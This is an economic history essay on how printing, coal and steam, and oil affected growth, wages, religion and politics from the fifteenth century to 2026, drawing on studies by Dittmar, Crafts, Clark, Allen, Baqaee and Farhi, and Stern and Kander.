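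Dittmar's explanation is that printing spread skills useful in trade. Long-distance merchants had to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men who "look forward to mercantile pursuits". Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Printers published hundreds of commercial arithmetics and merchants' manuals between 1480 and 1550, some with tables of interest and transport charges.

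The cities that printed books gained most from them, partly because books were heavy, easily damaged by damp and therefore expensive to transport. Carrying books about 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers added a fifth to their price, and sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Pamphlets and price lists travelled even less. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together.

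Later studies support this explanation without relying on Mainz, and suggest that what people printed mattered a good deal. Dittmar (2013), in *New media, firms, ideas, and growth*, estimated print's effect on population from the changes in supply that followed printers' early deaths, which presumably had little to do with a city's prospects. A death hurt the printer's own firm, but rivals moved in and the city's total output rose. Merchants' manuals had a particularly strong association with growth. Dittmar and Seabold found no robust relationship between growth and other kinds of printing. Queiró (2018) analysed 5.5 million books from 1450 to 1800 and found that a city's book production predicted its later growth, most strongly for books on technology and finance. Science books as a whole made no significant difference.

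### New wealth or migration

Cities can grow without becoming richer. In this period, more people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. A town with a press could have grown by drawing merchants, students and craftsmen away from neighbouring towns, with little gain for Europe as a whole. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but this estimate assumes that presses did not slow growth in towns without them.

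Wage data would help settle the question, because migration alone would not raise average pay. But the main collection covers only 20 cities. Only eight have records going back to the early 1400s, and all eight acquired a press, which leaves no cities without one for comparison. Skilled workers' pay rose relative to unskilled workers' pay after presses arrived. But there is little evidence of a general improvement in living standards, and Koopman's figures for English builders suggest a decline.

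Clark and Dittmar can both be right. Cities with an early press had about 3.2 million inhabitants in total in 1500. On Dittmar's lowest estimate, they had roughly 700,000 more people in 1600 than they would have had without printing, or about 1 per cent of Europe's population. If each of those people produced 50 per cent more in the city than in the countryside, Europe's output would have been about half a per cent higher. This rough calculation shows that printing could transform some cities without being visible in records of the whole economy. It excludes any contribution printing made to later industrial invention.

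### Printing and the Reformation

The effect on religion and politics is easier to see. Religious works made up 35 per cent of the more than 295,000 known publications printed in Europe between 1454 and 1600. After Luther circulated his theses against church practices in 1517, his supporters used cheap pamphlets in German to reach people who could not read Latin, and these pamphlets made him the first best-selling author.

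The economist Jared Rubin tested the connection in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), using distance from Mainz as a source of chance variation, as Dittmar did. He found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Demand for printing from Protestants, who encouraged lay people to read the Bible, cannot explain this result, because the presses came before Luther's campaign. The doubts about distance from Mainz also apply here. Mainz lay in the German lands where the Reformation began, so cities near it could have become Protestant for reasons other than printing.

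Dittmar and Seabold argue that both access to a press and competition between printers mattered. Almost 40 per cent of printing cities had only one firm, while just over 20 per cent had five or more. Protestant works spread most in cities where printers were already competing in 1517. Cities with more Protestant works in the first years of the Reformation were also more likely to pass laws establishing Protestant worship and public schools. In Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019), Dittmar suggested that the rush of competing printers may have contributed as much as the press itself to what followed.

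Political conditions helped the Reformation spread, since authority in Germany was divided among many princes and cities and no single ruler could close every press. Religious revolt was possible without printing. Followers of the Czech preacher Jan Hus fought off several crusades and kept their own form of worship in Bohemia for decades before any printer worked there. Their movement remained mostly regional, whereas Luther's reached much of northern Europe within a generation. Printing probably affected how far and how fast the Reformation spread more than it affected whether someone would challenge the Church.

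Printing also had harmful consequences. Printers on both sides of the Reformation produced propaganda, and the religious conflicts that followed included the Thirty Years War of 1618 to 1648. The war reduced the population of parts of north-eastern Germany by as much as 30 per cent and the output of German presses by about 80 per cent. Dittmar suggests that such conflicts may have cancelled out the economic advantage of printing in Germany and the Netherlands, where early print cities grew relatively slowly over the long run. Income per head does not measure the changes in belief and government.

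### Korea, China and the Ottoman Empire

Printing was much older in East Asia. Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century, and in the 1040s Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Movable type was less useful there because printers needed thousands of different characters. With woodblocks, they could carve a page once, store the block and print more copies when customers wanted them. By the sixteenth century, Chinese publishers were selling novels, medical handbooks and guides to the civil service examinations in large numbers. This trade flourished without Gutenberg's press, and it did not lead to a Reformation or an industrial revolution.

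Korean printers had metal type before Gutenberg, and their oldest surviving book printed with it dates from 1377. The royal court set up a type foundry in 1403 and used its type mainly to print small editions of scholarly and official works for officials and institutions. Korea's alphabet, announced in 1446, needed far fewer pieces of type than Chinese characters did, but the educated elite continued to write in Chinese. European printers, by contrast, worked for profit from the start and had to find buyers. Dittmar notes that their trade fell outside guild rules and that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist it at first.

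The Ottoman Empire had access to European printing technology. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Constantinople by the 1490s, but the sultan did not license a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727. Rubin and others have argued that sultans depended on Muslim religious authorities for their legitimacy, and that those authorities had reason to fear that printing would weaken their control of knowledge. However, there is little evidence of an outright ban on printing. Other historians point to the difficulty of setting Arabic script and to readers' preference for manuscripts. Ibrahim Müteferrika, who ran the new press, published only 17 works before he died in the 1740s, and part of the stock was still unsold, so the lack of permission had not been the only obstacle.

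## Coal and steam in Britain and Europe, 1700 to 1910

In 1600, printing presses were worked by hand, and muscle powered almost all other work in Europe too. Workers got their energy from food and draught animals got theirs from fodder, while most heat came from firewood. Wind and water supplied comparatively little power. The historian Tony Wrigley called this an "organic economy" because nearly all its energy came from plants. Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on population history, notes that this includes the energy people got from meat, since the animals had eaten plants.

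In an article for VoxEU, Wrigley explains that Adam Smith and David Ricardo expected growth to stop because production depended on plants, and the land to grow them was limited. Wool, leather and timber came from the land, and so in effect did iron, because smelting it took charcoal, which is made from wood. To produce more, a country had to farm worse soil or work its good soil harder, and either way the returns to extra labour and capital eventually fell.

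Coal comes from plants that grew over millions of years, so burning it takes up hardly any land today. An acre of woodland, cut no faster than it grows back, gives about as much heat in a year as a ton of coal. Wrigley estimated that matching the heat from England's coal output in 1800 would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of England (reported in Fernihough and O'Rourke, *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, 2014). For Britain as a whole, the figure was 15 million acres out of 57 million. By the 1850s, England and Wales alone were burning roughly 60 million tons of coal a year. Replacing that with wood would have taken more woodland than the entire area of Britain.

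That was also about the most energy that all the plants there could have captured. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley estimates this maximum for England and Wales at the equivalent of 56 million tons of coal a year. The estimate is very uncertain, and the practical limit was much lower.

Charcoal could in principle have fuelled Britain's iron production in 1800, but not in 1850. According to Economics Observatory, charcoal woodland covering half of Britain's land would have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. British furnaces made 180,000 tonnes in 1800 and 2.5 million in 1850.

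Coal replaced other energy sources slowly in England and Wales. It already supplied half the energy used there in the first decade of the eighteenth century, before Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine, and 92 per cent by the 1850s. Coal use per head doubled about every fifty years from the 1560s onwards. Households burned it for warmth, and manufacturers burned it under salt pans and dye vats, where a barrier kept the fumes away from the product. Smelting iron with coal was harder, because the fuel touches the ore and its impurities spoil the metal. Abraham Darby found a way to smelt with coke, a purified form of coal, in 1709, but the method became widespread only in the second half of the century.

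### From Newcomen's pump to high-pressure steam

Pumps and looms need motion, and Newcomen's engine of 1712 produced it from the heat of burning coal. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Mine owners used the engine to pump out water, which had stopped them from digging below about 50 metres. But the spray chilled the cylinder at every stroke, and reheating it used much of the coal. James Watt, who patented his engine in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. Later engineers raised the steam pressure, which got more work out of each pound of coal but required much better boilers.

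The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2004) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that a Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century needed 2. The share of the coal's heat that became useful work rose from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Coal use per horsepower halved roughly every fifty years.

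| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower | Steam's share of steam, water and wind power | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 47% | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% | £4.00 (in 1910) |

The costs are not adjusted for inflation and are for a Lancashire textile mill, except the 1760 figure, which is for Newcomen engines in mines. Sixty years after Watt's patent, Britain still got as much power from waterwheels as from steam.

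Steam power spread slowly mainly because low-pressure engines used too much coal to compete with water power from a good stream. Cornish tin mines had to pay very high prices for coal, so engineers there developed high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, and they found high-pressure engines worth the extra expense only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. At sea, coal took up space that could have held cargo, so in 1870 steamships could not profitably travel further than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could reach the Far East. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and agriculture used hardly any.

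### How much steam added to growth

Crafts used growth accounting to estimate what steam contributed to output per worker. He added the contribution from the extra steam machinery each worker had to the contribution from the fall in the cost of steam power. The calculation for stationary engines (those in factories and mines) from 1870 to 1910 is as follows.

1. In the prices of 1900, a steam horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, a saving of £3.90.
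2. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower, so the total saving was £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP.
3. Over forty years, that comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.
4. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and the engines earned 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives another 0.09 points a year.
5. The total is 0.14 points a year.

The second step uses a version of the share-times-saving rule. Like the upper limit for books, it gives a somewhat high estimate, because factory owners would have bought less power at the 1870 price.

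Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The working paper, Crafts (2003), gave lower totals of 0.38 and 0.21 for the last two periods because it left out steamships.

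Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. Its main effect came about 80 years after Watt's patent, whereas electricity took half as long in the United States. At its peak, steam accounted for perhaps a third of the growth in British output per worker. Over the 150 years, the contributions in the table add up to a rise in output per worker of a little under 30 per cent. That is far more than any comparable estimate for printing, but small compared with the eightfold rise in world income per head since 1800 on De Long's lower estimate.

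Steam also added less to productivity growth each year than computers did later. Information technology added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers were widespread but their effect didn't show in the productivity figures. Part of the gap comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but computers still contributed more after Crafts's rough correction for this.

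These figures could be too high or too low, depending on what one assumes about investment and spillovers. Investors who had not bought steam engines would have earned a return on something else. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) sets out the argument that only the cost saving should therefore count, which reduces steam's peak contribution from 0.41 to 0.21 points. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann had used this approach to estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine.

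Including spillovers would raise Crafts's estimates. Spillovers were probably small before 1850, since inventors originally developed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power, but they may have mattered more later. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered power more smoothly and made it easier to concentrate manufacturing in large factories and cities, an effect Crafts could not measure. His estimates also cover steam rather than all uses of coal, so they omit most of the benefit of cheap heat for homes, brickworks and iron furnaces.

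### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested whether being near coal began to affect the populations of European cities once people had coal-using technology. They used the populations of 2,147 cities between 1300 and 1900 and each city's distance from the nearest of 124 major coalfields. They allowed for coasts, rivers, rugged terrain and soil suitability for potatoes and grain, as well as for anything that affected all the cities of a country in the same period.

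A coalfield might have opened because a nearby city was growing and needed fuel, rather than the city growing because of the coal. To address this, the study used distance from Carboniferous rocks, which are roughly 300 million years old and often contain coal. This distance serves the same purpose as distance from Mainz in Dittmar's study of printing. In parts of Britain the rocks also contained iron ore, so some of the measured effect may be due to iron.

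Cities near coal grew no faster than others before 1750 but substantially faster afterwards, first in Britain and later on the Continent, which is consistent with coal-using technology spreading from Britain. The working paper attributes about 60 per cent of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900 to this technology.

The 60 per cent figure is much less secure than the difference between cities. Comparing cities can show that one 10 kilometres from a coalfield outgrew one 100 kilometres away, but not how much both gained, because anything that helped every city equally drops out. To estimate the total, Fernihough and O'Rourke needed a distance at which coal would have no effect. Their formula implies 10,000 kilometres, which is further than any European city was from coal. Using 1,000 kilometres instead would give a lower percentage. The abstract of the journal version (Fernihough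 and O'Rourke, 2021) gives the difference in growth before and after 1750 but not the 60 per cent figure.

As with printing, some of the growth was migration from other places, not new wealth.

### England without its coal

Gregory Clark, whose estimates for printing were also very low, concluded with Jacks in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869* (2007) that owning coal reserves made a negligible difference to English incomes in the period. This is a narrower claim than that coal itself made no difference.

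Clark and Jacks take their evidence from the rents that mine operators paid to landowners. The owner of a shallow seam can lease it now or wait. If deeper coal had been much more expensive to reach, owners would have expected prices to rise as the shallow seams ran out, and would have held out for high rents. Their earlier draft, *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, simulates this case and finds that rents in the 1740s would have been about 42 per cent of the price of coal at Newcastle. In a sample of more than 200 real leases, rents averaged about 10 per cent. Owners evidently thought that there was plenty more coal at little extra cost. Clark and Jacks infer that miners could have expanded output at any time before 1760 if enough people had wanted the coal. Demand then grew with population, incomes, cheaper shipping and new ways of making iron.

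Rents on this scale came to only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of national income, which is what England would have lost directly if the coal had belonged to somebody else. The draft also considers two larger losses:

- If all of England's coal had come by sea from Ireland or the Netherlands, the extra transport would have cost about 3.9 per cent of GDP.
- If Europe had had no coal at all, English households could have burned wood from the Baltic. Their fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of some 2 per cent of GDP in the 1860s. Industry would have lost at least another 4 per cent if it had gone on using as much energy, though much of the iron industry would probably have moved abroad.

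By comparison, Clark and Jacks estimate that income per head in the 1860s would have been at least 23 per cent lower without the new textile machinery.

These calculations are reasonable for the early decades but less so as coal use rises. Replacing household coal alone in the 1860s would have taken about 25 million acres of woodland, nearly the whole farmed area of England. Clark and Jacks acknowledge that such demand would probably have raised the price of Baltic wood, and that their conclusions weaken as the imagined economy moves further from the real one. Their study stops in 1869. By 1910 British mines were producing more than 250 million tons a year, equivalent to nearly 300 million acres of woodland, or about five times the area of Britain. The losses from doing without coal could therefore have been small in 1800 even if, as Wrigley argues, growth would eventually have stopped without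 it.

The results of Crafts, Fernihough and O'Rourke, and Clark and Jacks concern different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. Suppose a cotton mill spends £4 of every £100 of its costs on coal at the pithead, and would spend £8 in a town far from any mine. The owner builds next to the pit, and 500 workers and their families settle there. In a comparison of cities, the entire new town counts as an effect of coal. Without that coalfield, however, the mill could have opened elsewhere with costs about 4 per cent higher, and the nation would have lost only that 4 per cent. The saving from the mill's steam engine is a third quantity, which depends on the price of the waterwheel it replaced.

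The example leaves out one way location can add to national income. Mills that are close together share suppliers, skilled workers and ideas, which may make all of them more productive. If these gains were large, the national loss from having no coal would have been well above 4 per cent.

### Did cheap coal cause the inventions?

Clark and Jacks also take the inventions as given and ask what they would have cost to run on other fuel. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that cheap coal was one reason the inventions appeared. British employers in the eighteenth century paid high wages but little for energy, so they had an unusual incentive to replace workers with coal-burning machines.

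An invented example shows how wages and coal prices could determine where a steam engine was worth developing and buying. An engine saves a British employer £50 a year in wages and burns £30 of coal, which leaves £20 towards the cost of the machine. In a country where wages are a third lower and coal costs twice as much, the same engine saves £33 in wages but burns £60 of coal. Nobody there would buy it, and few people would spend years developing it. Once engineers have cut its coal use by three-quarters, the coal costs £15 a year there, and the engine pays in both countries.

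The history of steam fits this account fairly well. The first engines worked at coal mines, where fuel was cheapest. By the middle of the nineteenth century, when engines needed far less coal, manufacturers were using them on all the coalfields of northern France, Belgium and western Germany. Cornwall complicates the account, because high coal prices there led engineers to save fuel instead of labour. By the early 1830s their improvements were saving coal worth £84,300 a year.

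Prices can explain the direction of invention better than the amount of it. Joel Mokyr, who gives the main credit to the growth of useful knowledge, argues that without coal, inventors would have worked on substitutes. The Netherlands could import coal by sea and also had peat and wind, yet it industrialised later than Belgium. Other historians question whether British wages were as high as Allen believes. How much Britain would have lost without cheap coal depends heavily on whether Allen or Mokyr is right. It might have lacked the steam engine and much of what engines later did if Allen is right, but the loss would have been smaller if inventors had developed better waterwheels instead, as Mokyr's view suggests they might have.

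### Wages and living conditions

British workers waited decades for a substantial share of the gains. Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In a widely quoted version of Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, found a smaller gap. He calculated that the method that produced the 46 per cent figure should have given 39 per cent, and that Allen's wage series rises by 18 per cent, not 12. He then combined that wage series with newer estimates of national output.

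| Year (1770 = 100) | Output per worker | Wages, in terms of what workers bought | Wages, in terms of what the economy produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

The last two columns differ because British factories made goods such as cotton cloth, whose price fell faster than workers' living costs. The column for what workers bought is the right one for measuring living standards, and it shows wages lagging behind output until the 1840s. The final column is the right one for measuring how employers and workers divided the income, but Allen did not have the price data for it. He concluded that labour's share of national income fell from 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, whereas Crafts estimates that it rose to 60 per cent. Profits also grew, mostly at the expense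 of landowners, whose rents fell from 22 per cent of income in 1770 to 8.5 per cent in 1860.

Crafts makes a good case that capitalists did not take most of the gains from workers. Steam also seems not to have caused the slow growth of wages, since in his figures wages lagged while steam was still scarce and caught up after it spread. The early gains were small, and population growth also held wages down. Between 1770 and 1820 the British population grew by 1.13 per cent a year, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have supported without a fall in wages, so even an 11.6 per cent rise in wages was an improvement on the past.

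The size of the lag is still disputed. Two other recent estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 are 35 and 46.5 per cent, which would leave little or no lag.

Some workers also suffered severe losses that the averages don't show. Handloom weavers working at home did well at first, because spinning machines made yarn plentiful. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830 as power looms spread. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Threshing machines took winter work from many farm labourers, who rioted across the countryside between 1830 and 1832.

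Wages also don't measure the effects of smoke. Babies died more often in British towns than in the countryside. Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon attribute about a third of the difference in the 1850s to industrial coal use, according to a summary of their research by Economics Observatory. Other researchers found that children who grew up in smoky districts in the 1890s became shorter adults. Hanlon also found that heavy industrial coal use slowed employment growth in British cities between 1851 and 1911, probably because smoke made workers less productive and people less willing to live there.

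## Oil since 1859

The modern oil industry began in 1859, when Edwin Drake drilled a well in Pennsylvania. For decades afterwards, people mostly burned oil in lamps. Crude oil is a mixture, so refiners heat it to separate lamp kerosene from lighter and heavier liquids. Humby had this step in mind when he compared data with oil. Petrol, one of the lighter liquids, was close to a waste product until engineers built engines that could run on it. In 1910 oil supplied less than 4 per cent of the world's energy and coal about half, according to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*.

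### A fuel for small engines

A steam engine burns its fuel outside the cylinder, so it needs a furnace, a boiler and a supply of water. An internal combustion engine burns the fuel inside the cylinder, where hot gas pushes the piston directly. This engine can be small and light, but its fuel has to mix quickly with air and leave no ash, as petrol does. Petrol also holds about 45 megajoules of energy per kilogram, compared with 25 to 30 for good coal, and can be piped. Nikolaus Otto's engine of 1876 ran on coal gas and had to stay near a gas supply, whereas Karl Benz's car of 1886 carried its own liquid fuel.

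Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and had built 15 million by 1927. Some driving would have been possible without oil, since American manufacturers built more steam and electric cars than petrol ones in 1900. Aircraft had no such alternative, because by 1903 nobody had built a steam engine that could keep a person in the air for long. The Wright brothers' petrol engine of that year delivered about 12 horsepower and weighed roughly 80 kilograms. Airlines began flying jets, which burn kerosene, in 1952.

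Tractors reduced the need for fodder, as coal had reduced the need for firewood. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918, and feeding the country's draught animals took roughly a quarter of its cropland. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left, while the number of tractors had grown from about 250,000 in 1920 to 4.7 million. Farmers could use the land that had grown fodder to feed people or other livestock.

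At sea, oil took up less space than coal and needed no stokers. The Royal Navy ordered its first battleships fuelled entirely by oil in 1912, although Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. Merchant shipowners switched to oil-fired boilers and diesel engines over the next half-century. Chemists also turned oil and gas into plastics, fibres and solvents. World plastics production rose from about 2 million tonnes in 1950 to more than 400 million today.

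Nitrogen fertiliser owes more to coal and natural gas than to oil, though it is often credited to oil. Manufacturers combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia. The German company BASF opened the first large plant in 1913 and got its hydrogen from coke and steam. Most producers later switched to natural gas, though many Chinese plants still use coal. The fertiliser is one of the largest effects of fossil energy. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that about 40 per cent of the world's people depended on food grown with it.

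### Oil was added to coal

Oil overtook coal as a source of energy in the 1960s, about a century after Drake's well, but coal consumption kept rising.

| Year | Coal | Oil | Wood and other biomass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 480 | 25 | 581 |
| 1950 | 925 | 505 | 545 |
| 2000 | 2,116 | 3,542 | 1,096 |
| 2025 | about 3,970 | about 4,800 | – |

The figures are for world consumption, in millions of tonnes of oil equivalent. The 2025 figures are converted from totals in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), which uses slightly different definitions. *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports the coal total, and DB2 (2026), a contributor to an investors' forum, reports the oil total.

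Between 1900 and 2000, coal's share of world energy fell from 44 to 23 per cent, but the quantity burned more than quadrupled. A chart of shares therefore shows one fuel replacing another even though the use of both grew. The climate responds to the quantity burned, and the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025) that historians of growth have looked too much at shares.

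Fressoz also argues that the fuels depend on each other. In the early twentieth century, Britain's coal mines used 3 to 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels, about as much wood as the whole country had burned a century before. Cars burn oil, but making their steel requires coal, as does making the cement for roads and bridges. Diesel trucks, in turn, made coal cheaper to move.

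Oil did sometimes displace coal. Fressoz accepts that diesel engines replaced steam engines in the 1920s and 1930s. In North America, coal consumption fell by a third between 1920 and 1960, while oil consumption rose eightfold. Coal use then recovered there and grew enormously in Asia. World coal use might have grown even faster if ships, trains and home heating had continued to depend on it, though totals alone can't show how much faster. New energy sources also need not always add to old ones. Evans and Nam report that low-carbon sources met all the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025, although every major source of energy, including coal, reached a record that year.

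### A small share of spending

In 1972, most lorries, ships, tractors and aircraft would have stopped without oil, yet crude oil accounted for only 1.8 per cent of world GDP. Under the share-times-saving rule, losing a tenth of the supply would have cost about 0.18 per cent of output, and losing nearly all of it would have cost less than 1.8 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that rapid rises in the oil price have preceded almost all American recessions and seem to matter far more than the oil industry's size would suggest.

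The 1970s provided a test. The exporters' organisation OPEC restricted supply, and the price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to $11 in 1974. After further restrictions and the Iranian revolution, it reached $37 in 1980. The economists Baqaee and Farhi (2019) used these years in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* to see how far the rule goes wrong. They estimated that oil production fell 13 per cent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Because buyers could not easily do without oil, its price rose by much more than its quantity fell, and its share of world GDP went up to 7.6 per cent. They then calculated the loss in two ways:

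- With the share before the shock, as the rule requires, the loss is 1.8% × 13% = 0.23 per cent of world output.
- With the average of the shares before and after, it is 4.7% × 13% = 0.61 per cent.

The second figure is higher because people give up the least valuable uses of oil first. When petrol runs short, drivers skip outings before they stop driving to work. Each further barrel lost therefore does more harm than the one before, but the rule values them all at the price of the first.

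The ratio between the two results, about 2.6, doesn't depend on the 13 per cent, which Baqaee and Farhi admit is open to dispute. The calculation assumes that scarcity caused the whole rise in oil's share, so the ratio is too high if strong demand or hoarding also pushed up the price. But the calculation also leaves out the jobs and investment lost in a recession, which would increase the damage. Even 0.61 per cent is small next to the recessions of the period, and economists still disagree about how much oil and rising interest rates each contributed to those.

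A simple case of Baqaee and Farhi's model shows what happens with larger changes. It has two inputs, energy and everything else:

output = [s × E^((θ − 1)/θ) + (1 − s)]^(θ/(θ − 1))

Output and the energy supply, E, both start at 1, and s is energy's initial share of spending. The elasticity of substitution, θ, measures how easily other inputs can replace energy. When θ = 1, the formula reduces to E^s and energy's share stays constant. When θ is below 1, the share rises as energy becomes scarce. With an initial share of 5 per cent, output changes as follows.

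| Energy supply | θ = 1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +3.5% | +2.6% | +1.2% |
| Halved | −3.4% | −4.8% | −13% |
| Cut by 90 per cent | −11% | −31% | −79% |

An input can thus be both cheap and indispensable. Its low share of spending reflects the value of slightly more or less of it when it is plentiful, and is almost no guide to the harm from losing most of it. Because energy is hard to replace, extra energy is also less valuable, since the supply of other inputs then limits production. This fits the economist James Hamilton's finding, which Baqaee and Farhi cite, that rises in the oil price affect the economy much more than falls.

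Oil also becomes easier to replace with time. After the 1970s people bought smaller cars and power companies burned other fuels, and by 1986 oil's share of world GDP was back to its earlier level.

After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped, and in March world oil supply fell by 10.1 million barrels a day, about a tenth. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* (2026) calls this the largest disruption in the oil market's history. The price of Brent crude, an international benchmark, rose by about 65 per cent. Yet *Global economy so far resisting Iran war energy shock, IMF chief says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in August the head of the IMF said the world economy was so far resisting the shock. This might seem to show that oil no longer matters so much.

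However, the world kept burning nearly as much oil as before. Consumption in March was only 0.8 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, because companies and governments drew on their stocks. So far, the crisis has tested those stocks more than the world's ability to manage without oil. Fitzgerald also reports that construction for AI helped offset the damage. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had warned in June that a long disruption would push some countries into recession, according to AsiaOne's *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy* (2026).

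### Fuel or know-how

If energy matters most when it is scarce, its contribution to growth should shrink as it becomes abundant. Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, looked for this pattern in two centuries of Swedish data. They counted food, fodder and firewood as well as coal, oil and electricity. The value of this energy fell from around 90 per cent of GDP in 1800 to just over 10 per cent in 2000. The 1800 figure is so high partly because GDP leaves out some of what households grew and gathered for themselves.

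Stern and Kander estimated that θ was between 0.64 and 0.69, which means energy was fairly hard to replace. They then simulated the Swedish economy, holding one source of growth at a time at its 1800 level.

| What stays as it was in 1800 | GDP per head in 2000, compared with the full simulation |
|---|---|
| Quantity of energy | 42% |
| Quality of energy (the mix of fuels and electricity) | 79% |
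| Technology for using energy | 24% |
| Technology that makes labour more productive | 28% |

With all three energy factors fixed, income per head falls to a third of its 1800 level. Technology that makes labour more productive became the main source of growth only after 1950. Economists who study recent decades can therefore leave energy out of their models and still get good results.

The simulation probably overstates energy's role in the nineteenth century. It implies that labour-saving and other general technology got worse between 1850 and 1900, which is hard to believe. Stern and Kander found that this decline disappears if energy is harder to replace than they estimated. They had no Swedish figures for capital or labour before 1850. They also assumed that saving, population and invention would have followed their actual paths, though people would have behaved differently in a country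 short of energy.

Other economists credit engines and know-how with the growth. Stern and Kander cite a study of Britain from 1700 to 1915 in which Jakob Madsen and colleagues controlled for innovation and found that changes in coal production had no significant effect on labour productivity growth. Stern and Kander reply that the method picks up only short-run effects. They add that expanding coal use required innovation, so controlling for innovation may also remove much of coal's effect.

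Their own table partly supports the other side. Holding the technology for using energy fixed removes 76 per cent of Sweden's income in 2000, while holding the quantity of energy fixed removes 58 per cent. These figures add up to 134 per cent, so they can't be treated as shares of the credit. They overlap because petrol and engines are of little use without each other, and taking away either one removes much of the same gain. The counterfactual effect of oil and engines together is therefore large, but the effect of the fuel alone has no single value.

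### Carbon dioxide and dependence on exporters

The same fuels are the main cause of climate change. Energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, 1.1 per cent more than the year before, according to the Energy Institute. Fossil fuels still supplied 86 per cent of the world's energy. In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level for the first time in a calendar year, according to a Reuters report in the Oman Observer (2025). GDP includes the sale of the fuel but doesn't subtract the harm to the climate, so income figures so far overstate the benefits of the fossil-fuel transition. Much of that harm will fall on people not yet born. Carbon dioxide from the first Model Ts is still in the air, so the transition's full effects are not yet known.

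Oil also gave power to whoever controlled the reserves. In 1914, two years after ordering its oil-fired battleships, Britain bought a majority stake in the company that produced oil in Persia. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in 1960 to get better terms from foreign oil companies, and in 1973 Arab producers cut off exports to the United States because it supported Israel. A government funded by oil revenue also depends less on taxes, so it has less reason to listen to taxpayers.

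Oil importers remain exposed to supply disruptions and price rises. India buys 86 per cent of its oil abroad, Europe 75 per cent and China 73 per cent. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, so Iran could raise prices everywhere by threatening ships there. Shipping in the strait was still disrupted in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says* (2026).

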